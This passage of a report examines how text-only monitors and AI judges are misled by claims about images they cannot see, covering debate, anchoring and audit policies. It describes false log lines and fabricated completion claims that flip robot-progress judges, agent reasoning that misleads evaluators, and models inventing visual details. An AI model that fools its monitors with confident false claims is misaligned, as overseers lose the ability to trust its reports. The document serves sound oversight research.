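| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 35.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 39.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 48.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 7.9% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from splitting the task in two, because accuracy reached 63.7% even when the witness had read the false sentence. Hiding the sentence from the witness added about 20 points. For the other models, hiding it added at most 8 points, and it lowered Kimi-K2.5's accuracy by about 5 points.

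The arbiter improved on the description alone for all six models. Lai and Huang note that this improvement might not come entirely from reconciling two sources. The witness wrote a general description, and the arbiter also had to turn it into an answer to the question.

The arbiter never saw the image, so it was in the position of a text-only reviewer. But its instructions identified which account came from the image, and in this test the image was always right. Its success shows that a separate account from someone who looked is valuable, but not that a text-only reviewer can tell a true description from a false one.

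#### Models that did worse

Qwen3-Instruct was 10 points more accurate when given the image and text together than with the full procedure. Kimi-K2.5 did better with the procedure than with the image and text together, but did best (68.3%) with a single, stronger instruction to trust the image. Lai and Huang suggest that some models use accompanying text to work out what an unusual picture contains, even when the text is partly wrong. For example, a model could use a false sentence about a snowman in a garden to recognize that the picture contains a snowman.

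Other models did worse even with accurate text. On the strange pictures, GPT-5.1 was right 26.3% of the time with no text and 17.8% with a true sentence. That result is less certain, because no person had checked the "true" sentences and the two conditions used different instructions.

#### False text from another model

The size of the effect depended heavily on who wrote the false text. Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new sentences for 100 of the strange pictures and retested four models.

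| Model | Image and text together | Description alone | Two steps, witness does not see the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 61% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 60% | 85% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 84% | 54% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88% | 59% | 72% |

GPT-5.1's gain from the two-step procedure shrank from 76 points to 17, and the other three models did better when they saw everything together. The 7.9% therefore reflects one model's response to one style of false text. The text's firm wording may be part of the reason. GPT-5.1 scored between 39% and 48% with vaguer versions of the original false sentences, which was better than with no text. Confident, detailed sentences about what is in a picture did the most damage, and models often write their reasoning traces this way.

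### A single log line beside a robot video

Text can sway newer models too. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, asked three AI judges whether a robot in a short clip was getting closer to finishing its task or further away. They then added a one-line report of progress, supposedly from the robot's own log. For comparison, they added a neutral line about how the camera had recorded the frames.

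A judge could sometimes guess the answer without following the robot's movements. In this collection, for example, clips that showed progress usually came from the start of a recording. The researchers therefore played each clip both forwards and backwards, and counted it only if the judge answered correctly for the forward version and gave the opposite answer for the backward one. The table covers clips in which the robot was losing progress.

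| Judge | Clips | Changed to "progress" after the false line | Changed to "progress" after the neutral line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 |

Each judge had passed the check on a different set of clips. On the 56 clips where all three passed, the false line had almost no effect on Gemini but still had a clear effect on the other two judges.

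For each task, Zhao and Yang also had another model, GPT-6 Luna, write eight false claims that the task was complete. They tried these in turn until one changed the judge's verdict, and counted it as successful only if it worked a second time. Qwen accepted a false claim for 37 of 73 clips, compared with 7 when it was given unrelated log lines. In one clip, the robot's right arm never took hold of a pen, and Qwen at first described this correctly. After the false claim, it wrote that the log confirmed the task was complete. The same attack had no detectable effect on Gemini.

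Warning that the log might be wrong reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's changed verdicts from 32 to 1. But a warning can also make a judge ignore accurate text. It eliminated the gain of about 12 points in accuracy that Gemini had gotten from an accurate log on clips in which the robot was losing progress. Telling the judge to describe what it saw and use the log only where the two agreed preserved some of that gain, but gave less protection against wrong logs. *Gaming the Judge*, a January 2026 paper that Zhao and Yang cite, also found that an AI agent's written reasoning can mislead the models that evaluate its work.

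### Reading the evidence before the report

Reviewers can guard against anchoring on another person's answer by examining the image before reading anyone else's account of it. Pesapane says this protection takes the least effort. According to Conti and colleagues, radiologists in MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported group detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. The trial did not test the reading order separately, so the improvement may have had other causes.

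Pesapane's team tested whether it mattered if radiologists saw the AI's category before or after making their own assessment, and found little difference. AuntMinnieEurope reports that when radiologists saw the AI's category first, they followed the altered suggestions in 36.1% of cases. When they made their own assessment first, they changed it to match the wrong suggestion in 33.9% of cases. The two rates do not measure quite the same thing, because the first can include mistakes the radiologist would have made anyway, while the second is meant to count only correct assessments that the radiologist gave up. Assessing the image first may therefore help more or less than the small gap suggests.

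Roy and colleagues' models had also committed to an answer before they saw the false finding, and most still gave it up when a "radiologist" disagreed. In Lai and Huang's procedure, the first description could not be changed, and the arbiter was told to favour it when the witness was confident. Forming an independent view first seems to help little if the reviewer can quietly replace it after seeing another opinion.

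Protecting the first view has a cost, because that view may be the wrong one. Whether it is worth showing the reviewer another account depends on how often that account is right. The change in accuracy from showing it is:

q × (1 − a) × f − (1 − q) × a × s

Here *q* is how often the account is right, and *a* is how often the reviewer would be right without it. *f* is the share of the reviewer's mistakes that a right account corrects, and *s* is the share of the reviewer's correct answers that a wrong account makes wrong. The formula assumes that errors in the account are unrelated to the mistakes the reviewer would make alone.

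Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, a right account corrects half of their mistakes, and a wrong account makes 35% of their correct answers wrong. Showing the account then raises accuracy by about 6 percentage points if it is right 90% of the time, but lowers accuracy by 9 points if it is right half the time. There is no net effect when the account is right about 74% of the time. Dratsch's and Pesapane's teams made about 30% of the AI's suggestions wrong, far more than is likely in a working clinic, so their experiments measure the harm from wrong suggestions well but are a poor guide to the net effect.

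Some useful background information, such as earlier scans, is not another person's opinion. *Natural Language Processing and Graph Theory* (Binsfeld Gonçalves, Nesic and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which radiologists who compared a scan with earlier ones made more observations and more diagnoses. A radiologist who hasn't seen last year's X-ray cannot tell whether a nodule is new. Berbaum's findings suggest that radiologists can keep this benefit by looking at the new image first, then the old images, then the old report.

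Reading the images twice also takes longer. The researcher Michael Bernstein acknowledged this in an interview with AJMC (2026), but said that reading twice would reduce a radiologist's legal liability for a missed diagnosis. In his research, jurors were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the images only once, after seeing the AI's result.

Pesapane's team also recommends that radiologists write down their impression before they see the AI's. A radiologist might record "possible nodule, right upper lobe", then read the AI's draft and sign a report that the lungs are clear. A later reviewer could see the change and ask what caused it, even without the X-ray.

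## Debate before a judge who cannot see the image

Lai and Huang's arbiter worked from a single description of the image. In a debate, two models that can see the image argue for different answers, and a judge who can't see it decides between them. Suppose one model says a chest X-ray shows a nodule in the right upper lobe, and the other says the spot is only a rib crossing a blood vessel. The judge can't look at the X-ray, but each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

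*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debates like this for training AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two models give their answers and take turns making short statements, then a person picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

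The theoretical case for debate is that it can narrow a large question to a small one. Suppose a model states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous limit. An opponent who thinks the count is wrong has to say which half of the range contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A dispute about an X-ray can narrow in the same way, but it ends at a small patch of the image, and somebody has to look at that patch to settle the dispute.

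### A judge who sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier they trained to recognise a digit from only four or six of its pixels. Two players could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge then picked whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better.

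| Pixels the judge saw | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

The dishonest player had to name its digit at the start. The researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted the debate as a success only if none of them won. When the dishonest player did not have to name a digit at the start, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. The players were search programs that could test their moves against the judge, so the experiment shows what near-perfect debaters could achieve.

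A player could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them, so the judge could trust every pixel it received. Irving and colleagues consider this essential because two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin.

In many of the successful lies, the dishonest player claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player could not show a gap where an 8 would have had ink. Medical images raise a similar difficulty, because a single close-up can show a nodule but cannot show that the rest of the lungs are clear.

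The researchers also built a game for people, in which two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. If one debater truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye, the other can call it a blade of grass, but then has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. If a debater lies about the colour of a pixel, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win. If the opponent doesn't reveal it, the judge can take the claim as true.

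One checkable pixel can support many statements that the judge never checks. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games, but they did not run a formal experiment. If neither player could reveal a pixel, the judge would often have only the players' conflicting claims to go on.

### Debates about hidden articles

Later experiments often hid a text from the judge instead of an image. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters quoted passages as evidence and the judge could ask them questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that these debates helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 took their place.

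Kenton and colleagues ran debates between AI models on nine sets of questions. For three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read, and software confirmed that each quotation came from it. The judge was more accurate after a debate than when answering alone without the article, but less accurate than when reading the article. On the other sets, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

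One of those other sets, MMMU, has university-level questions with images. The judge could see the images too, so the experiment doesn't test how well a judge does without them. The judge was also the same model as the debaters, Gemini 1.5 Pro, because none of the other judges accepted images.

On every set, debate did better than *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single model. But the researchers had assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. When the consultant chose its own answer, the judge found it equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong, whereas in debates the judge was better at rejecting a wrong choice.

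*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debates where the judge lacks the decisive evidence from debates where the judge has it but needs help checking an answer. A debate about an X-ray the judge cannot see is of the first kind, but there is usually no software to confirm each claim.

### Four small models and a text-only judge

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested a judge that had no access to the image. Their procedure had four steps:

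1. Four vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered questions from three benchmarks. These were MME (yes-or-no questions about pictures), MathVista (visual maths) and MMMU.
2. For each pair of models, the researchers kept only the questions on which the two gave different answers.
3. Both models described the image, then argued for their own answers over two rounds. They could see the image throughout and read each other's earlier arguments.
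4. A text-only model with 32 billion parameters read the descriptions and arguments, then gave its verdict. On multiple-choice questions, it could pick an answer that neither debater had given.

For comparison, the same judge questioned one of the models alone for two rounds before answering. The table covers only questions on which that model disagreed with another model.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Judge's accuracy after consultancy | Judge's accuracy after debate |
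|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |

The last column shows the judge's accuracy in debates that involved Molmo-O, and the judge could do well by siding with Molmo-O's opponent. Molmo-O itself did not become almost twice as accurate.

A fairer baseline is the judge's expected accuracy if it picked one of the two debaters at random, which is roughly the average of the models' own accuracies, or 42%. After debate, the judge averaged about 59%. But always siding with Qwen2.5-VL in its debates would have made the judge right 55.0% of the time. Debate improved on this by 5.5 percentage points, and it improved on questioning Qwen2.5-VL alone by only 0.6 points.

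A judge can also make answers worse when one debater is much better than the other. MME asks yes-or-no questions, so exactly one model is right in each disagreement, and the published accuracies and disagreement counts imply that Qwen2.5-VL was right in about 73% of its disagreements with Molmo-O. Adhikari and Lapata report that both debate and consultancy lowered answer quality for this pair.

Some of the improvement may also have come from the judge solving questions itself, without relying on the debaters' arguments. One MMMU question asks how many molecules of the sweetener saccharin a chemist could make from given numbers of atoms. A judge that knows saccharin's formula can work out the answer, four, without the picture or a debate. The judge had over four times as many parameters as each debater, and the comparison doesn't report how well it did from the question alone.

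The clearest advantage of debate was that a model's share of wins was close to its accuracy. In consultancy, all the models except Qwen2.5-VL persuaded the judge considerably more often than they were right.

#### Two debaters who both changed their stories

One published debate concerns a map of hospital beds, on which a darker colour means more beds. The models had to say whether New Jersey had more than Georgia. In the first round, Debater A wrote that Georgia was darker and Debater B wrote that New Jersey was. In the second round, both reversed their descriptions. A judge can tell from the transcript that each debater contradicted itself, but not which state is darker.

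A judge can more usefully check a debater's claims against its own description of the image. In another example, a debater claimed to have counted cars and minivans, but its description mentioned only clouds and sky. The judge noticed the mismatch and rejected the claim. A debater that invented the same cars in its claim and its description would have passed this check.

#### Training on the verdicts

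Adhikari and Lapata also turned the judge's verdicts into training data. A text-only model, instructed to write "as if you can see the image", rewrote each verdict as an explanation. In the version published in November 2025, *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, training on these explanations raised LLaVA-OneVision's overall accuracy from 67.4% to 75.2%, but Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on MathVista fell from 56.7% to 53.0%.

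As with the rewritten hospital reports that Myronenko and colleagues used, a model had written these descriptions without seeing the images.

### When the models make the same mistake

If two models both overlook a nodule, they have nothing to debate. Adhikari and Lapata's counts allow an estimate of how often models share an error. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL disagreed on 625 of the 2,374 MME questions and agreed on the other 1,749. Their accuracies, 74.6% and 82.9%, amount to about 3,739 right answers in total. If every answer was a clear yes or no, exactly one model was right on each of the 625 disagreements. The remaining 3,114 right answers came from about 1,557 questions that both models got right. Both were therefore wrong on about 192 of the questions they agreed on.

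That leaves about 190 questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer. Qwen2.5-VL made about 406 errors, so nearly half of them would never have come up in a debate with LLaVA-OneVision.

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Before Agreeing*, found a similar pattern in three larger models, using 300 questions about fine visual details.

| Models' answers | Questions | Wrong answers |
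|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 192 | 34 |
| They disagreed (majority vote) | 108 | 51 |

Disagreement is still a useful signal. A reviewer who examined only the 108 disputed questions, 36% of the total, would have found 60% of the errors. But 18% of the unanimous answers were also wrong, and the vote could not distinguish them from the correct ones.

Discussion can also spread a mistake. In an example from *DREAM* (2026), models in a standard debate about a photo of a building described pink flowers and a bumblebee in detail, though the photo contained neither. They never reached the right answer in that debate, but they did when the system doubled the image's resolution beforehand, which suggests they needed a clearer view more than further argument. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

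*Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming* tests debating models by altering the image and checking whether they detect the change. This could expose a model that isn't using the image, even when all the models agree.

### Judges who prefer the more detailed answer

A judge who can't see the image may also favour whichever account contains more detail. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that had to choose the better of two answers about an image. In one example, the question was about the name of a park. One answer correctly stated that the picture did not show the name, while the other gave an invented name and said it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

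The researchers had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, whether or not it was true. They then compared the judges' choices with people's. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 40.6 percentage points less accurate when people had preferred the less informative answer, and GPT-4o was 59.0 points less accurate. Length explained only part of this, since GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points after the researchers made the answers equally long.

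These judges had the image but seemed to make little use of it. Removing it changed their accuracy by less than 3 points on the same benchmark and strengthened their preference for informative answers.

This preference makes some sense for a judge without the image. People chose the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so a judge that always chose that answer would have been right 68% of the time. None of the six judges tested did better, even with the image. But detail is a good guide only while detailed answers tend to be accurate, and a model can invent details without using the image, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the licence plate.

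Adhikari and Lapata's instructions may have encouraged the same preference. They told the judge to treat more detailed observations as more credible, and to rely only on observations with top marks for credibility, relevance and plausibility. The researchers warn that an eloquent model with a false description could mislead the judge.

### Evidence the judge can check in part

Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the judge partial access to the image. Kenton and colleagues' quotation software did something similar for articles by confirming that a passage was genuine without showing the judge the rest. The same approach could work for images and recordings.

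| What a model supplies | What the judge can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A line quoted from a transcript | Whether the transcript contains it | Whether anyone said it |
| A time in a recording | How those few seconds sound, if the judge can play them | Whether the rest of the call sounds the same |
| A crop (a piece cut from the image) | What that area shows, if the judge accepts images | What lies outside it |
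| The coordinates of a box drawn on the image | Whether another model pointed to the same place | What is there |

The crop has to come from software that holds the original X-ray, because the judge would have to trust the model again if the model supplied it. Both debaters should be able to choose a crop, since one choosing alone could pick a misleading view. One might show a close-up of the suspected nodule, and the other a wider view in which it lines up with a rib.

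Even a judge that accepts only text can compare coordinates. Wang and colleagues had each model draw boxes around the parts of the image that supported its answer, and measured how well two boxes matched:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

Boxes counted as matching if their overlap was above 0.4. When all three models gave the same answer, it was right 86% of the time if their boxes matched and 78% if they did not. With only 107 and 85 questions in the two groups, that difference could be due to chance.

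Boxes were more clearly useful when the models could look at the image again. In one case, a model boxed a white chair and concluded that a person's backpack was white. After seeing the other models' boxes, it re-examined the image and correctly answered grey. Removing the boxes from the full system lowered its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 80.7% to 77.5%. A text-only judge could have noticed that the boxes were in different places, but could not have told which one contained the backpack.

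A judge may need only a small part of the evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this with written sources in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They scored judges by balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), on which guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, the best judge without the source scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. In another test, the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to find 98% as many errors as the full source.

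If images work the same way, a crop of the right upper lobe could be nearly as useful as the whole X-ray for checking the nodule, but it would not help with a second nodule that neither model had mentioned. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a plausible but wrong document, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. A crop from another patient's X-ray could mislead a judge similarly.

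Acting on an uninformed judge's objections can also make answers worse. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions the answers were supposed to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it any feedback, the share rose to 87%.

A debate also has to take place while the image or recording still exists. If a clinic held the debate before deleting the recording of a phone call, and kept the ten-second clip that the models disagreed about, an investigator could listen to that clip later.

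## How a monitor should treat a claim it cannot check

A monitor often has to respond to a claim when nobody has kept the original image or audio and no second model is available to argue the other side. For example, it may have the sentence "There is a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" and a recommendation for a CT scan, but not the X-ray.

### Three policies

| Policy | What the monitor does | Best case | Main cost |
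|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless contradicted | Lets the CT recommendation through | Mistakes are cheap, or someone with the evidence would object | Coherent errors get through |
| Unsupported until checked | Sets the nodule aside until someone opens the X-ray | A mistake would be costly and the X-ray is available | Real nodules wait, or go unexamined if nobody can check |
| Conditional verdict | Reports that the recommendation is sound if the nodule is there | Someone else can settle the condition | The decision remains open |

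A monitor can accept claims by default in an app that captions holiday photos, where errors do little harm and the user can see the picture. Accepting by default also works in Irving and colleagues' pixel game, because the opponent can see the image and wins by exposing a lie. A text-only monitor usually has no such opponent, so a lack of contradictions mostly shows that the trace is coherent.

Nam and colleagues' judge had a web agent's screenshots, so it could treat the agent's claims as unsupported until it checked them. If a hospital has deleted an X-ray, nobody can confirm a reported nodule, and under the same policy a patient with a real one may never get a scan. The monitor also has to doubt "the lungs are clear" as much as it doubts a nodule, because both are perceptual claims. If it doubts only nodules, the hospital will miss more disease.

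A conditional verdict, such as "sound if the nodule is there", lets a text-only reviewer assess the inference without vouching for the perceptual claim, which it can't check. But a long trace may need many conditions. If a conclusion depends on ten perceptual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. The condition is also lost if the software records only "approved" or "rejected".

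The conditional verdict is still the best default for a text-only monitor, because the other two policies rely on information about the X-ray that it doesn't have. Someone then has to decide whether to order the scan, which requires knowing how likely the nodule is.

### The chance that the nodule is real

Bayes' rule, which appeared earlier in terms of odds, gives this chance directly:

chance that a claimed finding is real = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

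Here *p* is how common the finding is, *s* is how often the model reports it when it is present, and *f* is how often the model reports it when it is absent.

Suppose that 5% of X-rays show a nodule, and that the model reports a nodule in 90% of those and in 10% of the others (these figures are invented). Out of 1,000 X-rays, 50 show a nodule, and the model reports 45 of them. It also reports a nodule in 95 of the 950 X-rays without one. Only 45 of its 140 nodule claims, or about 32%, are correct, even though the model is correct on 90% of X-rays with a nodule and 90% of those without.

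#### A second reading that agrees

Now suppose a second reader with the same accuracy also reports a nodule. If the two readers' errors are independent, each reading counts separately:

ps² ÷ (ps² + (1 − p)f²) = 0.0405 ÷ 0.05 = 81%

If the second reader always makes the same errors as the first, their agreement adds no evidence and the chance stays at 32%. More realistically, the second reader might repeat the first reader's answer in some share *c* of cases and read independently in the rest. The second *s* in the formula then becomes c + (1 − c)s, and the second *f* becomes c + (1 − c)f.

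| Share of cases in which the second reader repeats the first | Chance that the nodule is real |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 100% | 32% |

A little copying removes much of the benefit of a second reader, because false alarms are rare and most of the ones that both readers report are copies. Two models can also share errors without seeing each other's answers. They may have learned from similar data, or a rib may cross a blood vessel in a way that misleads both. In Adhikari and Lapata's debates, nearly half of the yes-or-no questions that one model got wrong were also missed by its partner.

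Disagreement is also informative. If an independent second reader finds no nodule, the chance that there is one falls from 32% back to 5%, the same as before either reader looked at the X-ray.

#### When the trace does not mention a nodule

Silence needs its own calculation:

chance of an unreported finding = p(1 − s) ÷ (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With the same figures, the model reports no nodule in 860 of the 1,000 X-rays, and five of those have one. The chance that it has missed a nodule in any one of the 860 is therefore about 0.6%, which is fairly reassuring for a single patient, although the model has missed a tenth of all the nodules.

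This calculation assumes that the model was looking for nodules and would have mentioned one. Suppose it was instead asked whether a feeding tube was in the right place. It might then mention only 30% of nodules and invent one in 1% of the X-rays that have none. If its trace mentioned no nodule, the chance of one would still be 3.6%, not much below the original 5%. A monitor therefore has to know what the model was asked before it can treat an omission as a negative finding.

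### When it is worth opening the X-ray

The right response also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that opening the X-ray counts as 1 unit of loss, an unnecessary CT scan as 10 and leaving a real nodule unexamined as 500. The nodule has a 32% chance of being real. Now suppose the model had recommended surgery instead, and an unnecessary operation would count as 200.

| Response | Expected cost, CT scan | Expected cost, surgery |
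|---|---|---|
| Accept the claim | 6.8 | 136 |
| Dismiss the claim | 160 | 160 |
| Open the X-ray, with a reader who is never wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Open the X-ray, with a fallible reader | 11 | 75 |

The fallible reader removes half of the false alarms but also dismisses 4% of the real findings, roughly as the second readers did in Sossavi and colleagues' mammogram experiment. When the next step is a CT scan, consulting this reader makes matters worse, because dismissing even a few real nodules does more harm than the unnecessary scans. It is better to accept the claim and use the scan to check it. When the next step is surgery, the fallible reader is well worth consulting.

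The costs are invented, but the pattern is general. It makes most sense to accept an unchecked claim when acting on it is an easy way to test it and more accurate than checking first, and to check first when the action is hard to reverse.

### A review procedure

The monitor can do some of the work of checking a claim from the text, and some requires the image or recording.

| Step | Possible without the original image? | Evidence for the step |
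|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate perceptual claims from inferences | Yes | Tested, with judges that had the image |
| 2. Find the claims on which the decision turns | Yes | Partly tested |
| 3. Check those claims against records | Yes | Partly tested, on radiology reports |
| 4. Ask the model follow-up questions | Yes | Tested for monitoring in general |
| 5. Rerun the model with the image removed or swapped | Yes | Tested on sets of questions, not on single traces |
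| 6. Get an independent reading | No | Tested |
| 7. Pass costly cases to someone with the evidence | No | Second readings are tested; choosing cases by cost is a proposal |
| 8. Audit a random sample | No | In use in radiology; a proposal for reasoning traces |
| 9. Keep the source evidence | No | A proposal |

The sequence as a whole is also a proposal. Rahman and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sequence for evaluating models in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*. They extract the reasoning steps, verify them against the image, track how the model's beliefs change, and then alter the visual evidence to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They conclude that none of these stages is enough alone.

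#### Sorting the claims

Most sentences in the nodule trace are easy to sort, but some are harder. For example, "The nodule has grown since last year" reads like a conclusion but depends on what two images show.

AI judges can do this sorting well. Uppaal and colleagues compared four judges with two human annotators on 300 examples from maths, science and everyday photos. Three judges' labels correlated with the annotators' at 0.87 to 0.94, while LLaVA-NeXT's correlated at 0.54. Having the best judge describe the image first made no difference to its sorting, which suggests that a sentence's wording usually reveals its type. A text-only judge might therefore do nearly as well, but all four judges were given the image.

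#### Finding the claims that matter

A monitor can find the claims that matter most by changing each one in turn and checking whether the conclusion still holds. For example, a model might recommend a CT scan because it reports a nodule in the right lung. If the nodule were in the left lung, the recommendation would still make sense. If it measured only 3 mm, a scan might not be needed, and if there were no nodule, the recommendation would have no basis. The monitor should therefore ask whether the nodule exists and how large it is before asking where it is.

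*Faithful-MR1* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about images, makes a similar distinction. For visual maths problems, Gemini 3 Flash listed the facts a solver needed from each diagram. It then recorded whether a response stated each fact correctly and whether it used that fact as a "load-bearing premise". Models whose responses included more of the facts did not reliably get more answers right, so a trace full of accurate detail may still lack support for its conclusion. Gemini needed the diagram and the correct answer to make the list, but a monitor can judge from the text alone which claims an argument relies on.

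The written argument may not rely on the same evidence as the model did. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested this with 5,307 pairs of images that differed by one object, such as a backpack. Eight open models answered the same question about both images in each pair. The researchers measured how far the answer probabilities moved:

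shift = ½ × the sum of the changes in each answer's probability, ignoring signs

If removing the backpack lowers the probability of one answer from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises another's from 0.2 to 0.5, the shift is 0.3. The researchers checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the removed object. Some explanations omitted an object whose removal caused a large shift, and others mentioned one whose removal caused only a small shift. Explanations that models wrote after answering matched the shifts better than reasoning they wrote beforehand.

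A chest X-ray model could rely on a label showing that the image came from a cancer ward but mention only a nodule in its reasoning trace. A monitor that extracts every claim from the trace would still miss the label.

A claim's position in the reasoning may help a monitor decide what to check first. *SPD-Faith Bench* found that Qwen2.5-VL's attention to the image declined as its reasoning went on. A decisive detail that first appears near the end of a long trace may therefore be worth checking before one from the opening description, though the benchmark did not test this rule.

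#### Records and follow-up questions

The most useful record may be the upload log, which can show whether the model received a file, which patient it belonged to and what part of the body it showed. Checking the log would expose a mirage that followed a failed upload, and some cases in which the software sent the wrong patient's X-ray.

Medical records can then change *p*, the chance of a nodule before anyone considers the trace. If a CT scan last month showed a nodule in the right upper lobe, the claim is much more believable than if the scan had been clear.

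The monitor can also question the model. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring improved when researchers asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the replies. For the X-ray, the monitor might ask whether the spot could be the shadow of a nipple. If the model changes its answer, the monitor has a reason to send the case to a radiologist. If the model repeats its claim, the second answer is weaker evidence than an independent reading would be, because it is likely to repeat any error in the first.

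#### Removing or swapping the image

Even after the hospital has deleted the X-ray, a monitor that can still use the same model can ask it the original question several times with no image. It can also compare the model's usual answers to that type of question with and without images, as Asadi and colleagues suggest. A model whose answers barely change is not basing them on the images. Such a model reports a nodule equally often whether or not one is there, so *s* equals *f* in the nodule formula and the claim leaves the chance of a nodule at 5%.

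Swapping in other patients' X-rays is usually more informative than leaving the image out, because a model that responds strongly to a blank image may only be detecting that something is missing. Khanbayov and Kurban found that four commercial AI judges changed their verdicts 77% of the time when the image was blank but only 57% of the time when it was mismatched. Four open models did the reverse, changing their verdicts 24% of the time for blank images and 41% for mismatched ones. If radiologists have confirmed that the swapped-in X-rays are clear, the share in which the model still reports a nodule is also a direct estimate of *f*.

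If the hospital still has the original image, it can edit out the suspected nodule with software and see whether the claim disappears. Editing can also change the image in other ways. The experiments that removed objects from photos controlled for this by also running photos through the same software without removing anything. The models' answers shifted more when an object was removed than when the software only reproduced the picture.

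These tests show how a model tends to behave, but not what produced a particular finished trace. A claim that changes with the image can still be wrong. If a claim stays the same after the image is edited, the model may just have missed the edit, as with the AI judges. Khanbayov and Kurban found that judges' use of the image varied more with the kind of question than with the judge. A hospital therefore needs to run these tests on chest X-rays rather than rely on a good result for charts.

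#### Getting another reading

An independent reader should receive the image and the original question, but not the trace. Lai and Huang's results show why the reader's account and the trace should be kept separate until someone compares them. When their arbiter combined a blind description with the accompanying text, it improved 185 of GPT-5.1's 499 answers and worsened 13, compared with using the description alone. For Qwen3-Instruct, it improved 150 and worsened 52. A hospital that kept only the combined answer could not identify the cases where the arbiter had overruled a correct description.

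The people who review high-stakes cases also need a question that doesn't reveal the model's answer. For example, "What do you see in the right upper lobe?" directs the radiologist to the disputed area without mentioning a nodule. This question might lead them to overlook something elsewhere, so they should still read the whole X-ray if the decision depends on the rest of the lungs being clear.

### Random audits and keeping the source

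A monitor can use the formula only if somebody has measured *s* and *f*, which requires opening X-rays that nobody had reason to doubt. If a hospital checks only the traces its monitor flags, it will never learn how many nodules the model left out. It could instead recheck a random sample of all its AI traces, much as the English lung screening company does with its radiologists' reports.

Audits of silence need large samples because missed findings are rare. If 0.6% of the traces without a nodule claim conceal a real one, the chance of finding at least one such case is:

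1 − (1 − 0.006)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of X-rays the auditor opens. With 100 X-rays, this is only about 45%, so an audit that finds no errors is weak evidence that the model makes none. With 500, it is about 95%. Nodule claims need a smaller sample, since about two-thirds of them are false in this example. An auditor should therefore sample the two groups separately, and should read each X-ray before reading the trace to avoid anchoring on it.

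Audits are possible only while the evidence exists, so a clinic that deletes recordings after 14 days has to draw its sample within that time. It could then keep the sampled recordings for longer, along with those behind any conditional verdict that led to a high-stakes decision. This would intrude on fewer patients' privacy than keeping every recording, but the clinic would still need to tell patients about it.

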